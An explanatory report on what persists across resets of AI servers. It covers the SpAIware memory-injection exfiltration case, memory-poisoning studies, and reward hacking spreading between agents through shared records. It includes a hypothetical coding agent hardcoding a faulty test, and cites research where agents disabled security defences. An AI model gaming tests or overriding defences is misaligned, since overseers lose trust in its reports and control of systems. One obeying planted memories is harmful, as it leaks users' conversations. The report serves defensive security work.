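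Training is the slowest way for data from one run to reach another. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, but it may train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts if the user has left the training setting on. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can build one run's mistake into the weights.

Prompt caches are the least worrying of these stores. OpenAI explains that its caches hold the key-value data computed from the beginning of a prompt, not the text itself. The service reuses an entry only if a new request begins with exactly the same content and reaches a machine that holds the entry. The model would have computed the same data from that content, so the cache should save work without changing the answer, unless somebody has altered the stored data.

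At OpenAI's usual prices, ten requests with the same long beginning cost ten times as much as processing that beginning once if nothing is cached, but only 2.15 times as much with caching. Emptying the cache during a nightly reset costs far less than running without one, because the service only has to rebuild each entry once.

### The 2024 ChatGPT memory case

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a security researcher's blog post, describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. ChatGPT could save memories while reading a web page or document, and the researcher showed that text planted in a page could make it save a malicious instruction. The instruction then made the app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server in every new conversation. Starting a new chat, the only reset most users have, did not remove the instruction.

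In May 2024, OpenAI closed the researcher's first report, which covered only false memories, as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. The researcher sent a full demonstration in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September, in version 1.2024.247. The fix blocked the route the data took out of the app, but untrusted pages could still create memories. Embrace The Red therefore advised users to review their memories regularly and delete suspicious ones.

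In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use all of a user's past conversations as well as the list of saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. This makes information harder to remove. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information and any other source that contains it. The app can show a summary of what it remembers and list sources below an answer, but neither is complete.

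### How often planted memories work

Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier attack, MINJA, planted its text in over 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in over 70% on most datasets, but that those tests largely used idealised conditions.

A planted memory has an effect only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step for six models, using 700 pairs, each made up of a realistic document and a false memory. The ranges below run from the least to the most vulnerable model. The first row covers models that manage their own memory.

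| Step | Memories about preferences or beliefs | Memories meant to change an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A later conversation on a related subject retrieves it | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The model acts on it after retrieving it | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All steps succeed, related subject | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All steps succeed, unrelated subject | 0–1% | 0–5% |

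Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest planted memories and GPT-5.5 had the highest single rate, but the rates don't depend only on the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a memory system and document format like those of Claude or Gemini, so an operator can reduce the risk without changing the model.

Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and the Chinese assistant Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their main tests, so these figures show that real products had the weakness but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

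The best instruction the researchers tested as a defence told the model not to follow requests in outside documents to save memories. After automatic refinement, this instruction cut the saving rate to about 6% or less for every model, and users could still ask the assistant to remember things. But when they adapted their attack to the defence, Kimi K2.6 again saved 65% of the false memories about preferences or beliefs.

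Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal that an agent is vulnerable to planted memories. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91–97% of their tasks correctly when their memories were clean. Without defences, planted memories moved 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's chosen answer. Text from tools or other agents was more effective than text from the user.

Making an agent's memory more useful can also make it more dangerous. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and found that every class of attack planted memories that affected later sessions in both. Hermes was much more vulnerable. It saves information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, which helps with long projects but gives a planted instruction another chance to take effect each time.

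In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text and then gave an agent with one of five memory systems a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. In the basic tests, the text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Versions the researchers had refined for each system affected 9% to 46%.

Planted text generally had less effect as other memories accumulated. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, planted text affected no more than about 5% of later tasks. Frequently emptying a memory removes anything planted earlier, but these results suggest it may also leave the agent more vulnerable to the next planted text, because fewer other memories compete with it.

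Planted text also spread within the memory, because agents saved new entries that repeated it. In the basic tests, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted text received at least one of these later entries. An operator who deletes only the original may therefore leave copies behind.

All these studies used experiments rather than records of real attacks. They are strong evidence that planted memories can survive into later sessions, but they don't show how often attackers plant them.

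### Cheating that spreads through shared work

One run can also influence another without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AI agents learn from each other to cheat on automatic checks. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade working around the tests, so an honest agent had to fail that test or report it as faulty. Some agents could also read code their teammates had submitted, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

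| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Work from neighbours in a network of 256 agents, none of whom had cheated | 2% |
| Work from neighbours in such a network, at least one of whom had cheated | 44% |

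The models' weights never changed, so the agents must have picked up the behaviour from what they read. Part of the effect seems to come from the label, which agents often cited as a reason to copy. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could also learn from the code how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may explain why rejected cheats spread too.

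Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In the large networks, the rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Vaid did not reset any servers, so the study gives only indirect evidence about resets. The most relevant experiments gave agents a second problem with an empty team record. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With the shared record empty, switching to a fresh agent therefore removed most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat.

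A real reset often leaves the shared record in place. In many of Vaid's experiments, an agent first saw the cheat in a record the researcher had prepared, and that was enough for the cheat to spread. A freshly reset agent that reads such a record is in a similar position. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a shared memory or a training set has lasting effects, and whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so results may differ for other kinds of work.

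The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a group of 100 Google DeepMind research agents found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker and saved it in its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which misbehaviour seemed to spread through a message board, although the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

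### Keys, accounts and other machines

An intruder who has copied a valid password or access key can log in again after a reset, like any authorised user, without having left anything on the server. If the trusted image contains the same key, every reset restores it.

It is safer to keep keys out of the image and give each server new ones after it passes attestation, much as Bolted does with encryption keys. The operator also has to revoke the old keys, or the intruder's copies will still work. Keys that expire after a few hours limit the damage if the operator forgets to revoke them. But every server then depends on the system that issues the keys, which becomes a valuable target. If that system fails, no server can start work.

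Accounts are often stored in a central directory rather than on one server, so an account that an intruder created in the directory survives every server reset. At each reset, the operator can compare the accounts and their permissions with an approved list, which takes little time if a stateless server needs only a few accounts.

An intruder may also control another machine, such as an administrator's laptop or the server that builds the software images, and use it to attack the clean server again. After a suspected intrusion, the operator should therefore identify every machine that can log in to the server or supply its software, and reset those machines together. Resetting them one at a time while they are still connected lets the intruder move back to a machine that was just cleaned.

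### Options for each store

An operator can empty a store, make it read-only, set an expiry date, review what goes into it or record where each item came from. Each option makes the service less useful or more expensive to run, so the best choice depends on why the store exists.

| Store | Most suitable options | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Set an expiry date; start sensitive tasks without it | Users have to repeat themselves |
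| Agent memory | Review new entries; record their origin; set an expiry date | Staff time, and an agent that learns more slowly |
| Document databases | Make them read-only for the model; record each document's origin | The agent cannot add what it finds |
| Prompt caches | Empty them at each reset | The first request with each shared beginning is slower and dearer |
| Code repositories | Make the main copy read-only for the agent; review its changes | Finished work waits for approval |
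| Logs | Let servers add entries but not change them; restrict who reads them | More storage, and more private data to protect |
| Outputs used for training | Review them; record which run produced them | Less training data, and slower preparation |

Emptying the store is the most reliable option, and some products also let users avoid filling it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories. Personalised temporary chats can still read existing memories, so an unpersonalised one is the better choice for a user who suspects a planted memory. The drawback is that the assistant then has no information about the user's earlier work.

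An expiry date limits how long a planted item can last, but the copies that Yang and colleagues found would weaken this protection. If an agent repeats an old entry in a new one, the new entry normally gets its own expiry date. The operator can prevent this by giving each copy the original's expiry date, if the memory system can detect copies.

Review works best before an item enters the store. Vaid's results suggest that labeling a bad item "rejected" is not enough, so the system should keep new items where other agents cannot read them until they pass review. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

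If the system records which run wrote each item, an operator who finds a bad one can find everything else that run wrote. If it also records which runs read each item, the operator can trace copies of the bad item too. These records do not keep bad items out, but they take little storage and do not restrict the agent, so they make sense for every store that later runs read.

Logs are the exception to the advice to keep less, because investigators need them. OpenAI keeps the conversation logs it provides to business customers for 30 days, so a customer who discovers an intrusion later than that will have only the logs it has already downloaded. A model that reads logs should treat them as untrusted text, since an earlier run may have influenced their contents.

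### A coding agent whose server is wiped every night

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a server and resets the server every night, and the reset works perfectly. The code repository and the agent's notes file are on other machines because the agent needs them to continue its work.

On Monday, the agent encounters a test that expects a wrong answer, and it writes code that recognises the test and returns that answer. All the tests pass, so the repository accepts the change, and the agent adds a note about how it solved the problem. That night, the reset removes everything the agent wrote on the server.

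On Tuesday, the same model starts from the same weights and reads the repository and the notes. It finds a working cheat that the system has accepted. In Vaid's experiments, finding such a cheat led most of the agents to cheat. If nobody notices, the repository may contain several cheats by Friday, and programmers may have built other features on them.

| Measure | What happens to Monday's cheat | Cost |
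|---|---|---|
| Delete the notes every night | The explanation disappears but the code remains | The agent has to relearn the project each morning |
| Restore Sunday's repository and notes | The cheat disappears | Monday's honest work disappears too |
| Hold changes in a separate copy until they pass hidden tests or human review | The cheat probably never reaches the main copy | Good changes arrive later |
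| Record which run wrote each change and note | The cheat remains until somebody finds it, but the rest of that run's work is then easy to trace | A little extra record-keeping |

Holding changes for review is the best of these measures, but people may not have time to check everything. If the agent makes 40 changes and writes five notes a day, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change and two minutes on each note needs almost seven hours. The notes take only ten minutes of that, so the company could have a person read every note and use hidden tests to decide which changes need a closer look.

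The timing of the review matters too. The coding agent Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* notes that edits to this file do not apply in the middle of a session, so a reviewer who checks it between sessions can catch a bad instruction before the agent follows it. If the agent starts several sessions a day, a nightly check comes too late for some of them.

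The key that lets the agent change the repository should expire at the nightly reset. Otherwise, anyone who copied it on Monday can still add code on Tuesday, and the reset agent will read that code as part of the project.

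## How often to reset, and what it achieves against an intruder or a model

A nightly reset fits the working day, but an operator could also reset a server every hour or every month. More frequent resets give an intruder less time on the machine but interrupt more work and leave more hardware idle. Computer scientists were studying this trade-off long before language models, mostly on file, web and name servers.

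### Recovery on a timer

Administrators usually reinstall a server because somebody has noticed a problem. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), Castro and Liskov pointed out that a compromised server may appear to behave properly. They designed a service that resets its servers on a timer, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. A Byzantine fault is one in which a machine may do anything, including send false answers.

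The service runs on several servers, called replicas, which carry out the same requests in the same order. A client accepts an answer once enough replicas agree on it. The service needs 3f + 1 replicas in total to tolerate f faulty ones, so four replicas can tolerate one fault. In earlier designs this limit applied to the whole life of the service, so an intruder could exceed it by taking over one of the four replicas this year and another the next. With regular recovery, the limit applies only to a short period called the window of vulnerability.

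Each recovery has four main steps:

1. A timer interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program.
2. The program saves the replica's data to disk and reboots it with software from write-protected storage.
3. The replica replaces the keys it uses to communicate, so an intruder who copied the old ones can no longer impersonate it.
4. The replica compares its saved data with the other replicas' data and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

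This depends on a timer that an intruder can't slow down, a recovery program that an intruder can't change, and a security chip that never reveals its private key. Castro and Liskov suggested keeping the recovery program in part of the BIOS flash, because administrators could set most motherboards to require physical access for changes. That protection is harder to trust after the firmware implants LoJax and MoonBounce, so a new design would do better to rely on a root of trust.

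An attacker may also try to delay a recovery by flooding the network, so the replicas can time each other's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. A stateless deployment can easily do the same by raising an alarm when a reset is late.

Castro and Liskov tested a file-storage service with four replicas, using tasks that imitated software development:

| Test | Time to recover one replica | Time between recoveries | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown caused by recovery |
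|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small workload, 30-second reboot | 43 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 16% |
| Large workload, 30-second reboot | 144 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2% |
| Small workload, 1-second reboot | 13 seconds | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 27% |

The slowdowns were small because the replicas took turns recovering while the others kept working. But the tests simulated reboots with pauses and used software in place of the timer, the protected memory and the security chip. An AI server that takes up to an hour just to reimage could not follow such a schedule. In the test with the large workload, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds, and a server that has to reload a terabyte of weights faces a similar delay.

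The voting part of the design suits language models poorly. It requires replicas to give identical answers, but a model's answers often vary, and running four copies of a large model costs about four times as much as running one. Voting also helps little if one attack works on every replica. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend varying the replicas' operating systems, administrators and locations, but in a stateless deployment every server normally starts from the same image.

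They argue that timed recovery helps against any attack that takes longer than the window of vulnerability, even when the replicas are identical. This part of the idea applies directly to AI servers.

### Self-cleansing servers

Researchers at George Mason University developed a simpler approach without voting, called self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT). A group of virtual servers takes turns online. After a server has been online for a fixed time, the system deletes it, loads a clean image and puts another server in its place. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, Bangalore and Sood (2009) aimed to cut the time a web server is exposed to the internet from months to under a minute, with little effect on response times.

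In an article published by Symantec, the George Mason group used this exposure time as its main measure of risk. It is easy to measure because it depends only on the clock, so no one has to detect an intrusion. Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006) added hardware to keep an intruder from interfering with the cleaning, and applied the design to domain name servers, which help computers find websites by name.

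Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable* reported in 2008 that a demonstration name server went offline for cleaning every 45 seconds. Sood said the method suited short transactions but not streaming or large file transfers. Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano objected that the method replaced "one vulnerable server with another" and that attacks take milliseconds, not days.

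A later experiment partly supports Ptacek. In 2014, Nagarajan and Sood reported in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* that one rotation took the defender 44 seconds. An intruder interrupted while guessing passwords needed an extra 166 seconds to find the new server and start again. The intruder used ready-made attack tools, so this figure excludes the work of developing an attack, but an intruder doesn't have to repeat that work after a reset.

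Those 166 seconds matter if the server resets every minute. Elsewhere in the same study, the exposure time was four hours, and an intruder who could return within 166 seconds would have access for almost 99% of that time.

Frequent cleaning also limited the number of features an attacker might use. Nagarajan and Sood counted these features, which include running programs and open network ports. A fresh web server had 1,537 of them, rising to 1,565 after four hours of use and 1,699 after 32 days. They also found six new security issues after four hours and 68 after 32 days. These tests ran on a laptop with Windows Vista and gave every feature equal weight, so the numbers are weak evidence about an AI server. Still, a server that resets often will probably collect fewer careless changes.

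Nagarajan and Sood also propose alternating between different web server programs, so that an attack prepared for one may fail on the next. This is a better answer to Ptacek than faster rotation, but the operator has to maintain and secure two sets of software, and the list of approved measurements for attestation would be longer.

Very frequent cleaning reduces the number of requests a system can handle. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) tested a cloud website that refreshed half of the servers used in every request. Assuming that 10% of the traffic is malicious, the site's capacity fell by 65% in a configuration designed to resist attack for 108 seconds, and by 83% in one designed to resist for 12 days. According to Lee et al. (2018), exposure time should be short for security but long for performance.

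### How long an intruder stays

A simple model gives a rough idea of what more frequent resets achieve. Suppose break-ins happen at random at an average rate of r per day, and the operator resets the server every T days. The chance that at least one break-in has happened by t days after a reset is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T days between resets gives the share of time during which the server is compromised:

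**compromised share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

With one break-in a month on average, r is 1/30:

| Time between resets | Share of time compromised |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 68% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 1 day | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 0.07% |

Moving from monthly to daily resets reduces the compromised time from about 134 days a year to six. When resets are much more frequent than break-ins, the share of time compromised is close to rT/2, where r is the rate of break-ins and T is the time between resets, because a break-in happens on average halfway between two resets. Halving the interval then halves the compromised time.

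The model assumes that nobody detects intrusions, that every reset succeeds and that break-ins are independent. It also assumes that the security hole the intruder used stays open and that the next break-in is no more likely than the first. The last assumption is optimistic, because an intruder who knows the way in may return within minutes. If the same intruder gets back in one hour after every daily reset, the server is compromised 96% of the time, compared with 1.6% in the table. In that case, fixing the hole helps far more than resetting more often.

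The rate r is invented, and AI may change it in either direction. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the kernel flaws. The kernel also separates containers from one another on a Linux server. Frequent resets help close such flaws because a corrected image can reach every server within a day.

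### Break-ins that survive

Suppose that 1% of break-ins leave something that an ordinary reset doesn't remove, such as an implant in the management controller. With about 12 break-ins a year, the chance of at least one survivor is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, in one year and about 45% over five years. These figures are the same for monthly and daily resets, because T does not appear in the calculation.

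Shorter runs may reduce the 1% itself. An intruder who starts in the model-serving software needs time to gain control of the host, identify the hardware and prepare a change to its firmware. If daily resets interrupted this work so often that only 0.1% of break-ins survived, the yearly chance would fall to about 1.2%. But a well-prepared attacker might automate the whole sequence or work out most of it on a similar server elsewhere, and daily resets would then hardly change the figure.

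A survivor also stays much longer than an ordinary intruder. The same formula estimates the effect of adding an occasional deep reset, which restores all firmware by routes the old firmware doesn't control. The table assumes a deep reset removes every survivor.

| Ordinary reset | Deep reset | Share of time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | Once a year | 40% |
| Every day | Once a year | 7% |
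| Every hour | Once a year | 6% |
| Every day | Every 90 days | 3% |
| Every day | Every 30 days | 2% |

With daily ordinary resets and yearly deep ones, compromises that survive the ordinary reset account for most of the compromised time. Moving the ordinary reset from daily to hourly therefore reduces that time less than moving the deep reset from yearly to quarterly. For most deployments, a daily ordinary reset and a monthly or quarterly deep reset would be a sensible starting point. An operator should also do a deep reset after any suspected intrusion.

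### Theft between resets

The share of time a system is compromised is a poor measure of harm when the damage happens quickly. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, an intruder could copy 1 TB of weights in about 13 minutes, long before a nightly reset, and the reset would not undo the theft.

Resets become much more useful if something outside the server limits how much data can leave. Suppose the limit is 10 GB a day. In the example with one break-in a month, an intruder on a server that resets monthly has about 134 days of access a year and could copy 1 TB in nine months. With daily resets, the intruder has only six days of access a year, and the same theft would take about 17 years.

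An intruder who attacked 100 such servers and combined the pieces would need only two months, so the operator should also limit the total data that can leave the data centre. This estimate has the same weakness as the earlier one, since an intruder who can return at will gains far more than six days.

### What frequent resets cost

The most obvious drawback of resetting often is lost computing time. Suppose an ordinary reset takes 10 minutes, with a small image and a fast network, and a deep one takes two hours. A daily ordinary reset takes up 0.7% of a server's time. A daily deep reset takes up 8.3%, which would leave about 83 servers in a group of 1,000 out of service at any moment. A deep reset every 90 days takes up less than 0.1%.

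Rotation keeps a service available during resets but requires spare machines. In Nagarajan and Sood's example, five servers are online while three are being cleaned, which is 60% more servers than the service uses. That may be acceptable for small virtual servers, but spare eight-GPU machines are expensive.

Resets also interrupt work. A chatbot can send the next question to another server, which has to process the conversation again. An agent partway through a two-day task has to stop or save its progress where the reset doesn't reach. Like agent memory, saved progress can carry a planted instruction into the next run. Hourly resets might therefore increase the amount of material passed between runs. It is better to let an agent reach a natural stopping point, within a fixed maximum time, and to save only the files needed to continue.

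Repeated erasing wears out flash memory, but this is a small problem for the chips that hold firmware. Manufacturers commonly rate them for about 100,000 erasures, enough for over 270 years at one a day or about 11 years at one an hour. Wear matters more for solid-state drives. Many data-centre models are rated for roughly one full write a day over five years, so overwriting the whole drive every night would use up that allowance on erasing alone. Cryptographic erase causes almost no wear.

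Reflashing can also fail and leave a board unable to start. If this happened once in 10,000 attempts, an operator who reflashed one component on each of 1,000 servers every day would lose a board about every ten days. The operator can avoid most of these failures by checking firmware by attestation every day and rewriting it less often, at least for components that can produce a trustworthy report.

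### Wiping a server or preserving it

A reset removes evidence along with the intrusion. Amnpardaz discovered iLOBleed on servers that attackers had damaged. If the owners had thrown the boards away immediately, Amnpardaz would have had nothing to study.

The evidence may also show how the intruder got in. Without it, the operator may keep restoring a server with the same vulnerability. Nightly resets can even help an intruder by removing their traces. Nagarajan and Sood cite Verizon's 2013 report on data breaches, which found that intruders had been inside for more than 34 days on average before anyone discovered them. Daily resets would have erased a server's local evidence more than 30 times by then.

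When somebody suspects an intrusion, the operator has two main options:

| | Wipe at once | Isolate and preserve first |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's access | Ends, unless something survives the reset or the intruder returns | Ends once the operator cuts every connection, including the BMC's |
| Evidence in memory | Lost | Investigators can copy it while the power is on |
| Evidence on disks and in firmware | Lost | Kept |
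| How the intruder got in | May remain unknown | Easier to establish |
| The server | Back in use the same day | Out of use for days or weeks |
| Main danger | The intruder returns by the same route | Malware may destroy data before investigators copy it |

When an operator has many similar servers, it is usually best to preserve one or two affected machines and wipe the others once their logs are stored safely elsewhere. Keeping two out of 1,000 servers offline reduces capacity by 0.2%. If only one server is affected and the service cannot run without it, investigators can copy its memory, disks and firmware before the reset. Wiping immediately makes sense when malware is destroying data or the operator cannot isolate the machine.

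Routine resets need a lighter procedure. Each server can send its logs and firmware measurements to another machine as it works. The operator can also thoroughly examine a few randomly chosen servers before resetting them. If 1% of servers carried a hidden implant, examining five a day for a month would give about a 78% chance of examining at least one of them, though investigators would still have to recognise the implant.

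### Five kinds of adversary

Resets help much more against some adversaries than others:

| Adversary | What a reset removes | What this depends on | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in the model-serving software | Programs and files in the container | The intruder has not reached the host | A fix for the entry hole, and new keys |
| Intruder who controls the host | Everything in memory and on the disks; firmware changes only if the reset restores firmware | A recovery route the intruder couldn't alter | Attestation, new keys, and a reset of connected machines |
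| Supply-chain attacker | Changes made after the start, but not tampering in a chip or the trusted copy | Sound hardware and a sound image | Checks on suppliers and software builds, and gradual release of new images |
| Model that only returns text | Conversations and caches on the server | No program runs the text or treats it as an instruction | Review of output that people, programs or later training will use |
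| Agent with tools | Programs and files it created in its container | The container holds, and the agent has no administrator rights | Short-lived permissions, and review of shared files and memory |

Resets work best against an intruder who has not got beyond the model-serving software, because replacing the container is quick and sufficient.

An ordinary reset is still worthwhile against an intruder who controls the host, because most intruders probably don't alter firmware. But the operator can't tell from the reset alone whether that intruder did.

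Frequent resets may help a supply-chain attacker. If tampered software enters the trusted image, daily resets install it on all 1,000 servers within a day, while monthly resets spread over the month would install it on about 33 in that time. Frequent resets also distribute a corrected image just as quickly. An operator can keep most of this advantage by trying each new image on a few servers first, although the trial would probably miss a backdoor designed to stay hidden.

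A model that only returns text leaves almost nothing on the server for a reset to remove. Any lasting effect comes from what others do with its answers. For example, a programmer might copy insecure code into a product, or a developer might use the answers as training data. Resetting the server protects one user's conversation from the next user but does not change the answers people have already received.

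A reset is most useful against a model that acts as an agent with tools. The reset can stop programs the agent left running, delete files it hid in the container, and interrupt a task that would take several days.

The formula for random break-ins doesn't fit a misbehaving model well, because every run starts with the same weights and tendencies. The model may attempt to misbehave on many servers at once, which resembles the problem Castro and Liskov identified with identical replicas. The operator has to change the model, its task or its permissions to reduce the number of attempts.

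### Models and firmware

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a model altering a server's firmware and persisting through a reset. People made the firmware implants found in real attacks.

However, models have proved very good at finding firmware flaws. Google's and Anthropic's models, for example, found CVE-2026-97631. Neither model was trying to persist on a server, and the published accounts don't show that either could have.

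To persist through a reset, a model would need to find a flaw, reach the vulnerable component from inside its container, gain the necessary rights and make a change that will be accepted at the next start. runZero's researchers used several language models in their work on management controllers and still found it hard to get from a controller's operating system into its firmware. Better models could make these steps easier, so their difficulty in 2026 doesn't reliably predict their difficulty in later years.

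As with GPU implants, the absence of public cases is only moderately reassuring. For now, implants made by people are a better-supported reason to include firmware in a reset than implants made by a model, but the same precautions would remove either kind.

### Proposals in *AI Security Priorities*

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda for the field by researchers from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several other groups. It describes 18 areas of work, chosen with the help of interviews and a workshop of 14 experts. One area, the possibility that an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

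The section on such attacks is mainly about AI agents that act for an attacker, such as a dishonest employee, a criminal group, a state or another AI system. Most of the proposed work would also apply to a model acting without an attacker's direction. An agent is useful to an attacker because it is already inside the network and may have broad permissions. It can also choose its own next step, so the attacker may not need to send it commands that defenders could detect.

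Gekker and colleagues note that agents work at machine speed and can make thousands of attempts in parallel, but cannot plug in a USB device or follow someone through a locked door. A criminal group could use instructions hidden in a document to gain lasting access through an agent. Gekker and colleagues propose a catalogue of possible attacks, separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, controlled exercises, and standard tests of how easily outsiders can manipulate an agent.

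They also cite research by Irregular in which agents doing ordinary tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences when they met obstacles. This suggests that an agent could damage its server without aiming to persist, simply because a security measure prevented it from finishing a task. The exercises that Gekker and colleagues propose could end with a full reset, to measure what each attempt left behind.

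The rankings deserve some caution. The cost-effectiveness score is:

**average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

An area with no existing projects therefore scores five times as high as an equally important and difficult area with four projects. The calculation also converts a top rating of 5 into 100 points and a rating of 4 into 10. If all 14 experts gave an area a 4, its average would be 10, but if one of them gave it a 5 instead, the average would rise to about 16. Irregular helped design the method and sells services that the agenda recommends. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers examine it. The list is best read as the judgement of a small, well-informed group.

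Two other proposals would make resets more useful. One is to give each agent a temporary identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the rights of the person who started the agent. This identity could expire at the reset. The other is to build networks with a mathematically proven limit on how much data an agent can upload, which could slow the theft of weights between resets.

The agenda ranks a "secure weight module" eighth in importance. It would be a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and performs all the calculations that use them. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for inputs and results. The device would have no general-purpose operating system, and another circuit would continuously check that it performed only permitted operations.

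On such a device, a run could not change the stored weights, so the operator would not need to reload them at every reset. The next run would still depend on the device's firmware, which needs security updates and therefore has to be checked. A write-once store would also preserve any backdoor already in the weights. If it truly accepts only one write, replacing a faulty model would require replacing the hardware.

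Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production and suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss. The module is mainly meant to prevent theft, though someone could still train an imitation on the model's answers. For an operator who only wants to be sure that each run starts with the right weights, read-only storage and signed hashes already provide most of that assurance at a much lower cost.
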